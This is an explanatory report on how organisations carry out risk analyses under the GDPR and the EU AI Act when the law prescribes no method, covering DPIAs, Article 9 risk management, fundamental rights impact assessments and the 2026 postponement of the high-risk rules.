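# Risk analysis for AI and data-protection compliance when the law prescribes no method

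## What a risk analysis is and why EU law asks for one

A risk analysis is a written account of what could go wrong with an activity, how likely each problem is, how badly it would hurt someone, and what the organisation in charge will do about it. Two EU laws require one from many organisations that build or use machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of information about identifiable people. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs AI systems whether or not they handle such information. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to select staff. Both laws require the organisation to find and reduce the risks to people, and both largely leave it to decide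 how.

### Fixed rules and risk-based rules

A legislator who wants companies to hold less information about their customers can set a fixed rule, such as "delete customer records after 30 days", which makes compliance easy to check. The legislator can instead tell companies to "take measures appropriate to the risk". Companies then need a risk analysis, because nobody can tell which measures are appropriate without first estimating the risk. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes the EU's approach to AI in similar terms, as one where duties grow with the intensity and scope of the risks a system can generate.

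The open wording has advantages, but it makes the law less predictable. A duty to match safeguards to the risk requires more of a clinic holding HIV test results than of a florist holding a delivery list, and it still applies when the technology changes. A 30-day limit applies equally to both and does not address harms its drafters failed to foresee. Under the open wording, however, the florist cannot be sure of having done enough until a regulator or a court looks at the case, and two careful companies can reach different answers.

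*From Principles to Rules* (2024) attributes much of the difference between rules and principles to timing. Policymakers settle a rule's content when they draft it, whereas companies settle a principle's content later, when they interpret the text and act. Principles also give regulators far more discretion. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) draws on the legal economist Louis Kaplow to argue that rules cost more to write but are more efficient if people apply the law often. That would favour rules for a technology that is spreading through ordinary life. The same paper accepts that a statute may have to rest on principles anyway, and says the EU moved towards them after critics called the first draft of the AI Act strict and inflexible.

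The final AI Act mixes the two. The legislators classified AI systems as prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, or unregulated. They judged the risk once for everyone, so these tiers work much like a fixed rule. Within the high-risk tier, though, each company has to analyse its own system. The legal scholar Ebers criticises the tiers as predefined and inflexible, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the opposite complaint about the analysis, finding that the Act "suffers from uncertainty of application" when the technology is complex and the planned use is new.

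The legislators expected technical standards to supply the missing detail, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), conceding that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

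### Who has to do the analysis

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, such as a name, a CV or a record of where a phone has been. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The AI Act defines its own roles, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes.

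One organisation can hold several roles. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is the deployer of that software and a controller for its applicants' data. The company that developed the software is the provider, and it is also a controller for the training if it decided to train the software on the records of past borrowers. A bank that builds the software for its own use is provider, deployer and controller.

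The GDPR's main form of risk analysis is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*, a page from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that a controller must carry one out where its use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, and certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use the system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists these deployers as public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of some credit and insurance systems. Where a DPIA already meets some of the FRIA's requirements, the FRIA complements it.

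### Models, systems and their life cycle

People often use "AI model" and "AI system" as synonyms, which causes trouble in a risk analysis. A model is the mathematical part, a set of numbers called parameters that capture the patterns in the training data. It needs other components, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it (*Recital 97* of the AI Act). *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a voice translator that contains three models: one turns speech into text, one translates the text, and one speaks the translation. If the first model gets a word wrong, the third may pronounce the mistake fluently, and a team that tests each model separately can miss this. The risk also depends on how the model is used. A transcription model that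 takes notes for a book club poses little danger, while the same model in an asylum interview might lead to someone losing their case.

The EDPS divides the life of a system into nine phases:

1. Inception: the team defines the problem and selects a type of model.
2. Data acquisition and preparation: it gathers the training data, checks them and puts them into a usable format.
3. Development: it trains, tests and tunes the system.
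4. Verification and validation: it checks that the system meets the requirements from the first phase, on data kept apart for the purpose.
5. Deployment: it installs the system where people will use it.
6. Operation and monitoring: users work with the system while staff track its performance.
7. Continuous validation: staff keep testing a system that goes on learning while in use. Other systems skip this phase.
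8. Re-evaluation: the team compares the results with the risks on its list, and may find new ones.
9. Retirement: the organisation takes the system out of service.

An organisation that buys a finished system usually takes no part in the early phases of its development, where many of the risks arise. The EDPS therefore wants buyers to evaluate the risks before they commit any budget.

### Why machine learning needs its own analysis

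A reviewer can find the rules in ordinary software by reading its code. If a program refuses loans to everyone under 21, somebody wrote that rule into it. A trained model may have no such line of code. The EDPS describes a system trained on historical records from a time when men held certain jobs, which may learn that men are the best candidates for them, although nobody decided that it should. Some models are simple enough to inspect, such as the EDPS's example of a formula that prices a property at 100,000 plus 50 per square metre, 10,000 per room and 30,000 per point of a postcode score. A reader can see how much the postcode counts. A neural network used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays has millions of parameters and can't be read this way, so staff have to study it by changing the input and watching the output.

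A model also makes mistakes when nothing has broken. A screening tool that is right 98% of the time will give the wrong result for 1,000 of 50,000 applicants, and a programmer cannot fix those cases one by one as bugs. The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. The EDPS notes that facial recognition systems perform poorly on faces from groups that are scarce in the training data. An overall accuracy figure can completely hide such differences.

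An AI system's performance may decline even if nobody changes the software. For example, a model trained on last year's job applications may perform worse on this year's if applicants now describe their skills differently. This is usually called data drift, and the EDPS lists it as a cause of inaccurate output. Because of drift, an assessment that was correct at launch can be wrong a year later.

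A model may also retain parts of its training data. The risks listed by the EDPS include a system disclosing training data in its output and a controller failing to erase someone's data completely. A company that trains a model on its customer records on day 10 and deletes the records on day 30 has obeyed the 30-day rule described above, but the model may still be able to reproduce parts of those records.

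### The general process of ISO 31000

The EDPS builds on the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risks of any kind. The standard is about risks to an organisation's objectives, so the EDPS takes the objective to be using data without infringing people's rights. A school's plan to take a class to a lake illustrates the steps. The school first decides that it will accept no risk above "medium".

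To **identify** the risks, the school lists what could happen and why in a table called a risk register. Pupils may forget their lunch or get sunburnt. A weak swimmer may get into difficulty without an adult noticing.

To **analyse** the risks, the school estimates the likelihood and severity of each entry and combines them into a rating. The EDPS reproduces a four-by-four grid for this. A forgotten lunch has a high likelihood but very limited severity, so its rating is low. Sunburn has a high likelihood and limited severity, which gives a high rating. Drowning is unlikely but has the highest severity, so its rating is very high.

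**Evaluate.** The school compares the ratings with the limit it set. It can accept the forgotten lunches. The other two risks need treatment.

**Treat.** The EDPS names four options: avoid the risk, mitigate it, transfer it or accept it. Hats and sun cream reduce the likelihood of sunburn to low, which brings its rating down to medium, within the limit. The school can hire a lifeguard to make drowning less likely, but the grid rates everything in its most severe column "very high", however unlikely, so the rating stays the same. Insurance would transfer the school's financial loss but would not protect the child. On this grid the school has to avoid the risk, for example by keeping the class out of the water.

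**Review.** The school checks whether the measures worked and repeats the risk analysis when something changes, for example when it plans a trip to a different lake.

Another school might let the children swim because its grid has more levels, and on that grid a lifeguard does lower the rating. Both schools applied their methods correctly, but they reached different decisions because they chose different scales.

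### What "no prescribed method" means

EU law leaves organisations in much the same position as the two schools. It sets some of what the analysis must contain and achieve, but not the detailed procedure, the scales or the threshold.

For example, the AI Act's provision on risk management, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take account of data from after the sale, and adopt measures to address them. Besides this content, the provision prescribes an outcome, which is that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It gives no scale for rating risks and no figure above which a risk is too great. Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but they have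 to choose ones that suit the system's purpose themselves. *Bounding the Black Box* claims more broadly that no major framework for AI anywhere has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, says controllers can use "the DPIA methodology of their choice". It wrote this in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), when it announced an optional template for recording the results. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a version for public consultation, still calls on controllers to set out their levels of likelihood and severity, what each level means, how they rank risks and which ones they accept. The EDPS declines to rank the risks in its own guidance, because likelihood and severity depend too much on the particular case.

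This freedom has led to separate guidance from the French, German and Spanish authorities, among others, which the law firm Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all* calls a patchwork. The national authorities now plan to adopt the EDPB's template or align their own with it. The European Commission opened a consultation on a FRIA template on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*), and deployers will have to use the final template. A common form makes assessments easier to compare, but two deployers can still answer the same question on different scales.

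A pending reform of the GDPR would have the EDPB draw up a common methodology as well as a common template, and the Commission would adopt both in a binding act, according to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

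## What the GDPR and the AI Act require and what they leave open

Five articles of the GDPR and three of the AI Act deal with the risks that machine learning systems pose to people. A city that buys software to score housing benefit claims is a useful example because most of these articles apply to it.

### Duties that apply to every controller

Article 24 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2016) requires every controller to take measures that make its processing comply with the regulation, and to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Processing means doing anything with personal data, from collecting them to deleting them. The controller must choose measures that suit the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing and the risks to people's rights and freedoms. It must also review the measures and update them where necessary.

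Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller to build in safeguards from the moment it decides how to process the data, so the city would have to consider them while still comparing products. Article 32 requires both controllers and processors, which are companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, such as a cloud host, to provide security appropriate to the risk that someone destroys, loses, alters, discloses or gains access to the data. It lists encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate".

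Articles 25 and 32 let an organisation take account of the state of the art and the cost of a measure, but Article 24 mentions neither. The city can argue that expensive encryption is unnecessary for a low-risk file, but not that obeying the GDPR as a whole would have been too expensive. Article 25 also contains something close to a fixed rule that, by default, a controller may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose, with no allowance for low risk or high cost.

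Article 25 binds controllers but not the companies that make their software. A recital says only that those companies should be encouraged to take data protection into account. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but are not binding. The city is therefore responsible for safeguards in a product that somebody else designed. The AI Act fills part of this gap by placing duties directly on the provider.

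None of the three articles requires a separate risk document, though even the florist with a delivery list has to judge the risk.

Recitals 75 and 76 give some help with that judgement. Recital 75 covers physical, material or non-material damage that processing can lead to, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's data. It also lists circumstances that are not harms in themselves, such as processing children's data or the data of a large number of people. A team that copies the whole list into its risk register will end up with an entry like "children's data", for which nobody can estimate a likelihood because it isn't an event.

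According to recital 76 of the GDPR, the controller should determine the likelihood and severity of a risk from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The controller should use an "objective assessment" to establish whether there is a risk or a high risk. The regulation therefore has two levels of risk, but it doesn't define the border between them or explain what makes an assessment objective. A four-by-four grid like the one in the EDPS guidance is one way to find the border, and the regulation neither requires nor forbids it.

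### When a DPIA is due

Article 35 requires a DPIA when a type of processing, "in particular using new technologies", is likely to result in a high risk. The controller must finish it before the processing starts. One DPIA can cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks, so several cities that use the same software in the same way could share one.

This creates a practical problem, because the controller needs some idea of the risk before it can tell whether it has to assess the risk. The GDPR deals with this partly by listing three cases that always need a DPIA:

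- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where the results lead to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public

The city's scoring software belongs to the first case. This holds even when a caseworker takes the final decision, because the article covers decisions based on the automated evaluation, even if they are not fully automatic. National authorities must also publish lists of operations that need a DPIA and may publish lists of operations that do not.

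For everything else, the data protection authorities agreed on guidelines in 2017, known as WP248, with nine criteria:

1. evaluation or scoring of people
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. large-scale processing
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees
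8. innovative use of technology
9. processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service

In most cases, a controller whose processing meets two of the criteria should carry out a DPIA. The housing software meets at least three: it scores people, it contributes to decisions that seriously affect them, and many of the claimants are vulnerable. An online magazine that emails the same digest to all its subscribers may meet only the criterion of scale, and the guidelines give this mailing as an example of processing that needs no DPIA.

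The test is quick, but it counts features of the processing and does not measure the risk. Some processing needs a DPIA even if it meets only one criterion. A controller may also decide that processing that meets two or more poses no high risk, but it should document its reasons. The criteria leave room for disagreement too. Machine learning clearly counted as innovative technology in 2017, but a controller could now argue that a standard spam filter that uses it does not.

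Processing based on a legal obligation or a public task is also exempt from a further DPIA if a statute regulates the specific operation and the legislator already carried out a DPIA when adopting that statute, unless national law requires another. A general statute on housing benefit with no provisions on automated scoring would not exempt such scoring.

### What a DPIA must contain

Article 35(7), in the part of the GDPR headed *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, sets four minimum contents.

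The controller must systematically describe the processing and its purposes. The city would have to explain which data the software uses, where they come from, what the score means and what a caseworker does with it.

It must assess, separately from risk, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes. If three simple rules could sort the claims as well as the model does, the city would struggle to show that it needs ten years of claimants' bank records, however securely it stores them.

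The impact assessment must cover the risks to the rights and freedoms of "data subjects", the GDPR's term for the people the data are about. This term is narrower than the one in Article 35(1), which refers to natural persons in general. A wrongly refused claim also hurts the claimant's partner, who may not appear in the data at all. Leaving the partner out would be unwise, because the next item also refers to "other persons concerned".

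Finally, the controller must set out the measures it plans to take against the risks, including safeguards and security measures, and the mechanisms it will use to demonstrate compliance.

The article also regulates part of the procedure. A controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. This is the member of staff or outside expert who advises it on the GDPR. The controller must also ask the people affected or their representatives for their views "where appropriate", and review whether the processing still matches the DPIA, at least when the risk changes. The data drift described earlier could be such a change. The city's software may have been accurate enough when the DPIA was written but no longer be so two years later.

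The law leaves the rest to the controller, including the scales and the length of the document. It does not require the controller to publish the DPIA.

### When the controller must consult the authority

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing if the DPIA shows that the risk would be high without mitigating measures. Read literally, this would apply to nearly every DPIA, including those for projects whose risks the controller has already dealt with, because a DPIA is only required where a high risk is likely.

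Recital 84 supports a narrower reading, under which the duty arises when the controller cannot reduce the high risk with measures that are reasonable given the available technology and the cost. Under the WP248 guidelines, too, the controller must consult if the residual risk (the risk left after mitigations) is still high. Their examples of such risk include consequences that people may be unable to overcome, such as a threat to their life, the loss of their job or serious financial trouble. They also include risks that will obviously occur, for example because the controller has not fixed a well-known security flaw.

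The controller has to send the authority the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, and the planned safeguards, among other things. If the authority thinks the processing would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six weeks for a complex case. It can suspend these periods while it waits for information. It can also use its other powers, including the power to ban the processing. If the authority doesn't respond by the deadline, that doesn't count as approval, since recital 94 preserves its right to intervene later.

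This is one of the few places where a rating in the risk analysis has a direct legal effect, and it is a weak point of a self-chosen method. If the city rates a wrongful loss of housing benefit "significant" on its scale and another city rates it "maximum" on its own, the first may end up with a medium residual risk and the second with a high one. Only the second would contact the authority, although both run the same software. An authority can still challenge the first city's rating, but it may not learn of the project until somebody complains.

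### Article 9 of the AI Act: the provider's risk management

Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, so the provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A provider can still conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which include the housing software.

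Article 9 itself survived the 2026 amendment unchanged. The consolidated text published by the European Commission has ten paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a "risk management system". Here "system" means an organisational procedure, not software.

**Paragraph 2** makes this a continuous process over the whole life of the AI system, with four steps. The provider first identifies the risks of intended use, such as wrongly low scores for people with irregular incomes. It then evaluates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as caseworkers treating a low score as a reason to open a fraud investigation. Third, it evaluates risks that emerge from data collected after the sale. Finally, it adopts risk management measures.

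The last step calls for measures against the risks identified in the step on intended use, but doesn't mention risks that arise from misuse or emerge after the sale. A provider might conclude that it must document the risk of improvised fraud investigations but need not address it. Paragraph 5 makes that conclusion hard to defend, because it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, all the risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2.

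**Paragraph 3** sets the most important limit by restricting the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The housing software's provider can reduce wrong scores by using better training data, and can reduce the risk that caseworkers trust the score too much by telling them how often it is wrong. The provider can do very little about a city that employs too few people to hear appeals, so that risk lies outside its duty, even though a slow appeal makes the effects of a wrong score much worse.

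If the limit is taken literally, the harder a risk is to reduce, the more easily a provider can claim that Article 9 doesn't cover it. Such a risk would also escape the acceptability test in paragraph 5. But a provider can give users information about almost any risk, so there are few it can do nothing about. It also defines the system's intended purpose, and can often remove a risk by narrowing it. For example, the provider of the housing software could exclude claims from self-employed people if the model cannot score them reliably. However, "reasonably" remains undefined, and the paragraph that sets the limit doesn't specify whether a measure can be unreasonable because of its cost.

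Paragraph 4 deals with conflicts between measures. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and these interact. Detailed logs help the city find out why a claimant received a low score, but they also create another file of sensitive information that someone could steal. The provider must consider such effects and strike "an appropriate balance", but the Act gives no formula for doing so.

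Paragraph 5 requires the residual risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall, but does not specify who judges this. It ranks the measures for reducing risk, starting with design changes. The provider must also consider what knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. For example, a warning about confidence intervals may be adequate for a statistics office but useless to a caseworker who does not know what they are.

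**Paragraphs 6 to 8** require the provider to test the system, both to help select measures and to show that the system performs consistently and meets the legal requirements. The provider must test before putting the system on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. For example, it might decide that the rate of wrongly rejected claims must not differ by more than two percentage points between single parents and other claimants. Setting the figure first prevents the provider from loosening it after a bad result. The provider could still choose a generous figure, such as ten points, but the threshold must be appropriate to the system's purpose, and an authority could object that ten points is not.

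Such a test may require sensitive data. To check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the provider usually has to know who belongs to it, and the GDPR restricts the use of that information. Article 4a, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) added to the AI Act, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They may not pass the sensitive data on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deployers and providers of other systems now have the same permission, which the original Act gave only to providers of high-risk systems.

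**Paragraph 9** requires the provider only to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. It does not require a lower level of risk for them.

Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets a provider that already runs a risk management process under another EU law, such as the one on medical devices, combine that process with the one Article 9 requires. For AI in regulated products, the 2026 amendment empowers the Commission to limit Article 9 and other requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and requires it to adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. The amendment also takes AI in machinery out of the direct scope of Article 9, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules.

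### Article 27: the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires only some deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a FRIA. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must carry one out for the systems in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Any other deployer must do so only if it uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The city therefore needs a FRIA for its housing software, and would need one for software that ranks applicants for jobs at the town hall. A supermarket chain that uses the same software to rank its own applicants does not need one. A public hospital also does not need one for an AI system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since such systems are not listed in Annex III.

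The text on the European Commission's page requires the deployer to describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the information from the provider
- how it will organise human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

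Unlike a DPIA, the deployer's assessment does not have to cover whether using the system is necessary and proportionate. It also only has to set out what the deployer will do once a risk has materialised, whereas a DPIA must contain measures to address the risks in advance. The city could meet this planning requirement with a good complaints procedure, even if it did nothing to make wrong scores less frequent. In practice, the GDPR would still require it to reduce wrong scores, because its claimants' data are personal data.

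The deployer carries out the FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, and it must update the information when something changes. It reports the results on a completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. The article does not require the authority to approve the results, and it sets no level of risk at which the deployer must not use the system.

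In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticised the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Comparison with the GDPR supports the criticism of the safeguards. The GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of the people affected where appropriate, but Article 27 contains no such duty, and a recital says only that deployers could involve them. The criticism of the scope is weaker where the system uses personal data, since a private deployer will often have to carry out a DPIA even if it does not have to carry out a FRIA.

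Penalties are also uneven. A provider that neglects Article 9 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and a controller that neglects its DPIA risks up to €10 million or 2%. In each case the higher figure applies to large companies. Article 27 is not on the AI Act's list of infringements that carry the €15 million fine, so the consequences of breaching it depend mainly on national law. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, a department of the Commission, fine infringements outside that list, but only for the limited group of systems it supervises.

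In the original text, a FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the FRIA's requirements, and it was unclear whether the deployer had to repeat the material. The amended Article 27(4) lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The city can therefore reuse its description of the software and much of its risk analysis, but it would still have to check the risks to people whose data it does not process and add any missing items, such as how often the software will be used.

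### Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The most capable count as models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread widely through other products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. Providers of these models must evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act leaves the method open here too. A provider can follow an approved code of practice or a harmonised standard, or demonstrate to the Commission that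 it complies by other adequate means, according to the law firm activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### The duties compared

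| Duty | Who owes it | Risks to whom | Contents fixed by law | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 24: general measures | Every controller | Natural persons | Measures that ensure and demonstrate compliance; reviews where necessary | Choice of measures; way of estimating the risk |
| GDPR Article 25: protection by design and by default | Every controller | Natural persons | Safeguards from the design stage; by default, only the data needed for each purpose | Choice of safeguards; how to weigh cost against risk |
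| GDPR Article 32: security | Controllers and processors | Natural persons | Security appropriate to the risk of loss, alteration, disclosure or access | The level of security; the type and frequency of tests |
| GDPR Article 35: DPIA | Controllers whose processing is likely to cause a high risk | Mainly the people the data are about | Description; necessity and proportionality; risks; measures | Scales, ways of combining ratings, format |
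| GDPR Article 36: consultation | Controllers whose DPIA shows a high residual risk | As for the DPIA | Submission of the DPIA, purposes, means and safeguards before processing starts | The point at which a residual risk is high |
| AI Act Article 9: risk management | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system may affect | Four continuous steps; tests against thresholds set in advance; acceptable residual risk | Scales, metrics and thresholds; who judges acceptability |
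| AI Act Article 27: FRIA | Public bodies, private providers of public services, users of certain credit and insurance systems | People and groups likely to be affected | Six items; notification of the authority | Rating of risks; any limit on the risk; involvement of those affected |
| AI Act Article 55: systemic risk | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The public and society as a whole | Evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Code of practice, standard or another adequate method |

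### When the AI Act's duties start

The GDPR's duties already apply, so the city needs a DPIA before it uses its software. Articles 9 and 27 of the AI Act do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as shown in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

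Sources give different dates for the postponement because the regulation went through several formal steps. The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in its official title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

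The late standards were a main reason for the delay. Without a standard, a provider has to work out for itself what an adequate risk management system looks like, and may have to rebuild it when the standard arrives. In recital 40 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU also blame the lack of alternative guidance, and conclude that such problems would raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

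The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to its own confirmation that standards or other support were available, with the present dates as the latest possible ones. The final text contains only the fixed dates, so the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Companies can therefore be certain when they must comply, but not how. The recital asks the Commission to have guidance and other support ready in time.

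Under a further exception, the rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, a single unit is enough to qualify the whole type and model for this exception. A provider that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to private employers in 2029 without an Article 9 risk management system. A competitor that launches an almost identical tool in January 2028 would have to comply at once.

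Under this exception, replacing a machine-learning model with a different type probably counts as a change in design. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on newer data does, since retraining keeps the architecture but can change who gets a low score. The exception is narrower for systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change, so the city could not rely on the exception indefinitely to keep using an old version of its housing software.

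### The proposal for a common DPIA method

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed reforming the GDPR through a separate law known as the Digital Omnibus, which is still pending. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would have to develop EU-wide lists of operations that do or do not need a DPIA, in addition to the common template and methodology described earlier. These lists would replace the national ones. The Commission could modify the EDPB's drafts before adopting them.

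The methodology matters more than the template because it could prescribe the scales and how to combine them, which would reduce the freedom controllers have today. How much it would reduce that freedom depends on its content, which nobody has drafted yet.

In their February 2026 press release *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and EDPS call the common templates and lists for DPIAs "positive" but do not comment on the Commission's power to modify what the EDPB drafts. That power would give the Commission, which is not a data protection authority, the final decision on how to assess risks. In the same release, the two bodies object to giving the Commission a comparable role elsewhere in the proposal, where it would decide which data stop being personal after pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes).

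The proposal is not yet law, since the member states must still agree the final text with the Parliament. *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament to the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. On 17 November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. Controllers who start a DPIA now should therefore follow the current Article 35.

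### Joint guidelines on the two laws

The Commission and the EDPB are also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, as the EDPB announced in the report on its *109th Plenary meeting*. In March 2026 an EU official said that the guidelines would contain practical examples and would not wait for the pending amendments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). They had not appeared by June, when the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected a first draft soon and thought a final version possible by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*, 2026). The IAPP also reported that an EDPB legal officer at a conference had named transparency and risk assessment among the topics.

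Guidelines of this kind cannot change either law, but they could settle questions that both leave open. For example, the city needs to know how much it may rely on its provider's Article 9 documentation in its DPIA. The AI Act obliges deployers to use the provider's instructions and technical information in a DPIA where they apply. But those documents describe the software in general, and the provider may never have tested it on the city's housing benefit claimants.

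## What counts as a risk: harm, breach of a rule, loss to the organisation

Three employees of the city that scores housing benefit claims may each name a different risk. A caseworker worries that a family will lose its home because of a wrong score. A lawyer worries that the city has not told claimants about the scoring, as the GDPR requires. The finance director worries about compensation claims and bad press. The first risk is harm to people, the second is breach of a rule, and the third is loss to the organisation. A team that mixes them in one list will struggle to rate the entries, because a lost home and a missing notice have no common scale.

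### Harm to people

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, Article 3(2) defines risk as "the probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with the severity of that harm. The Act doesn't define harm, but Article 9 directs the provider to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The GDPR does not define risk. In *What could possibly go wrong?*, Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025) infer from the regulation's text that a risk is a possible negative consequence of data processing that would fall on people rather than directly on the controller. They compare this with environmental law, where a developer must describe a project's likely effects on the environment, not on the developer.

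Risk analysis needs a broad notion of harm. If a clerk reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity and tells nobody, the neighbour loses no money and may never find out, but the clerk has still interfered with the neighbour's right to a private life. Kloza and colleagues accept that a risk to a right can exist without any harm or damage in the ordinary sense. Compensation under the GDPR does require actual damage, so a team that lists only the harms someone could sue over would miss cases like this one.

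### Loss to the organisation

Most companies already keep a risk register, and it usually records what could hurt the company. ISO 31000 ties risk to objectives, so under it a company whose objective is profit will look for threats to its profit. *How is a DPIA different from a security assessment?*, from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, quotes the data protection authorities' WP248 guidelines as saying that a DPIA takes the perspective of the people the data are about, while risk management in fields such as information security focuses on the organisation.

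Assessing harm to people and assessing loss to the organisation can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an online shop discovers a flaw that lets outsiders look up its customers' addresses. It estimates a 1% chance per year of a fine and lawsuits costing €2 million, an average of €20,000 a year. Repairing the flaw would cost €150,000, so the shop might leave it alone for years. This calculation omits the harm to a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. It also uses the probability that the shop will have to pay, which can be far lower than the probability that somebody gets hurt, because victims often cannot trace the harm to its source.

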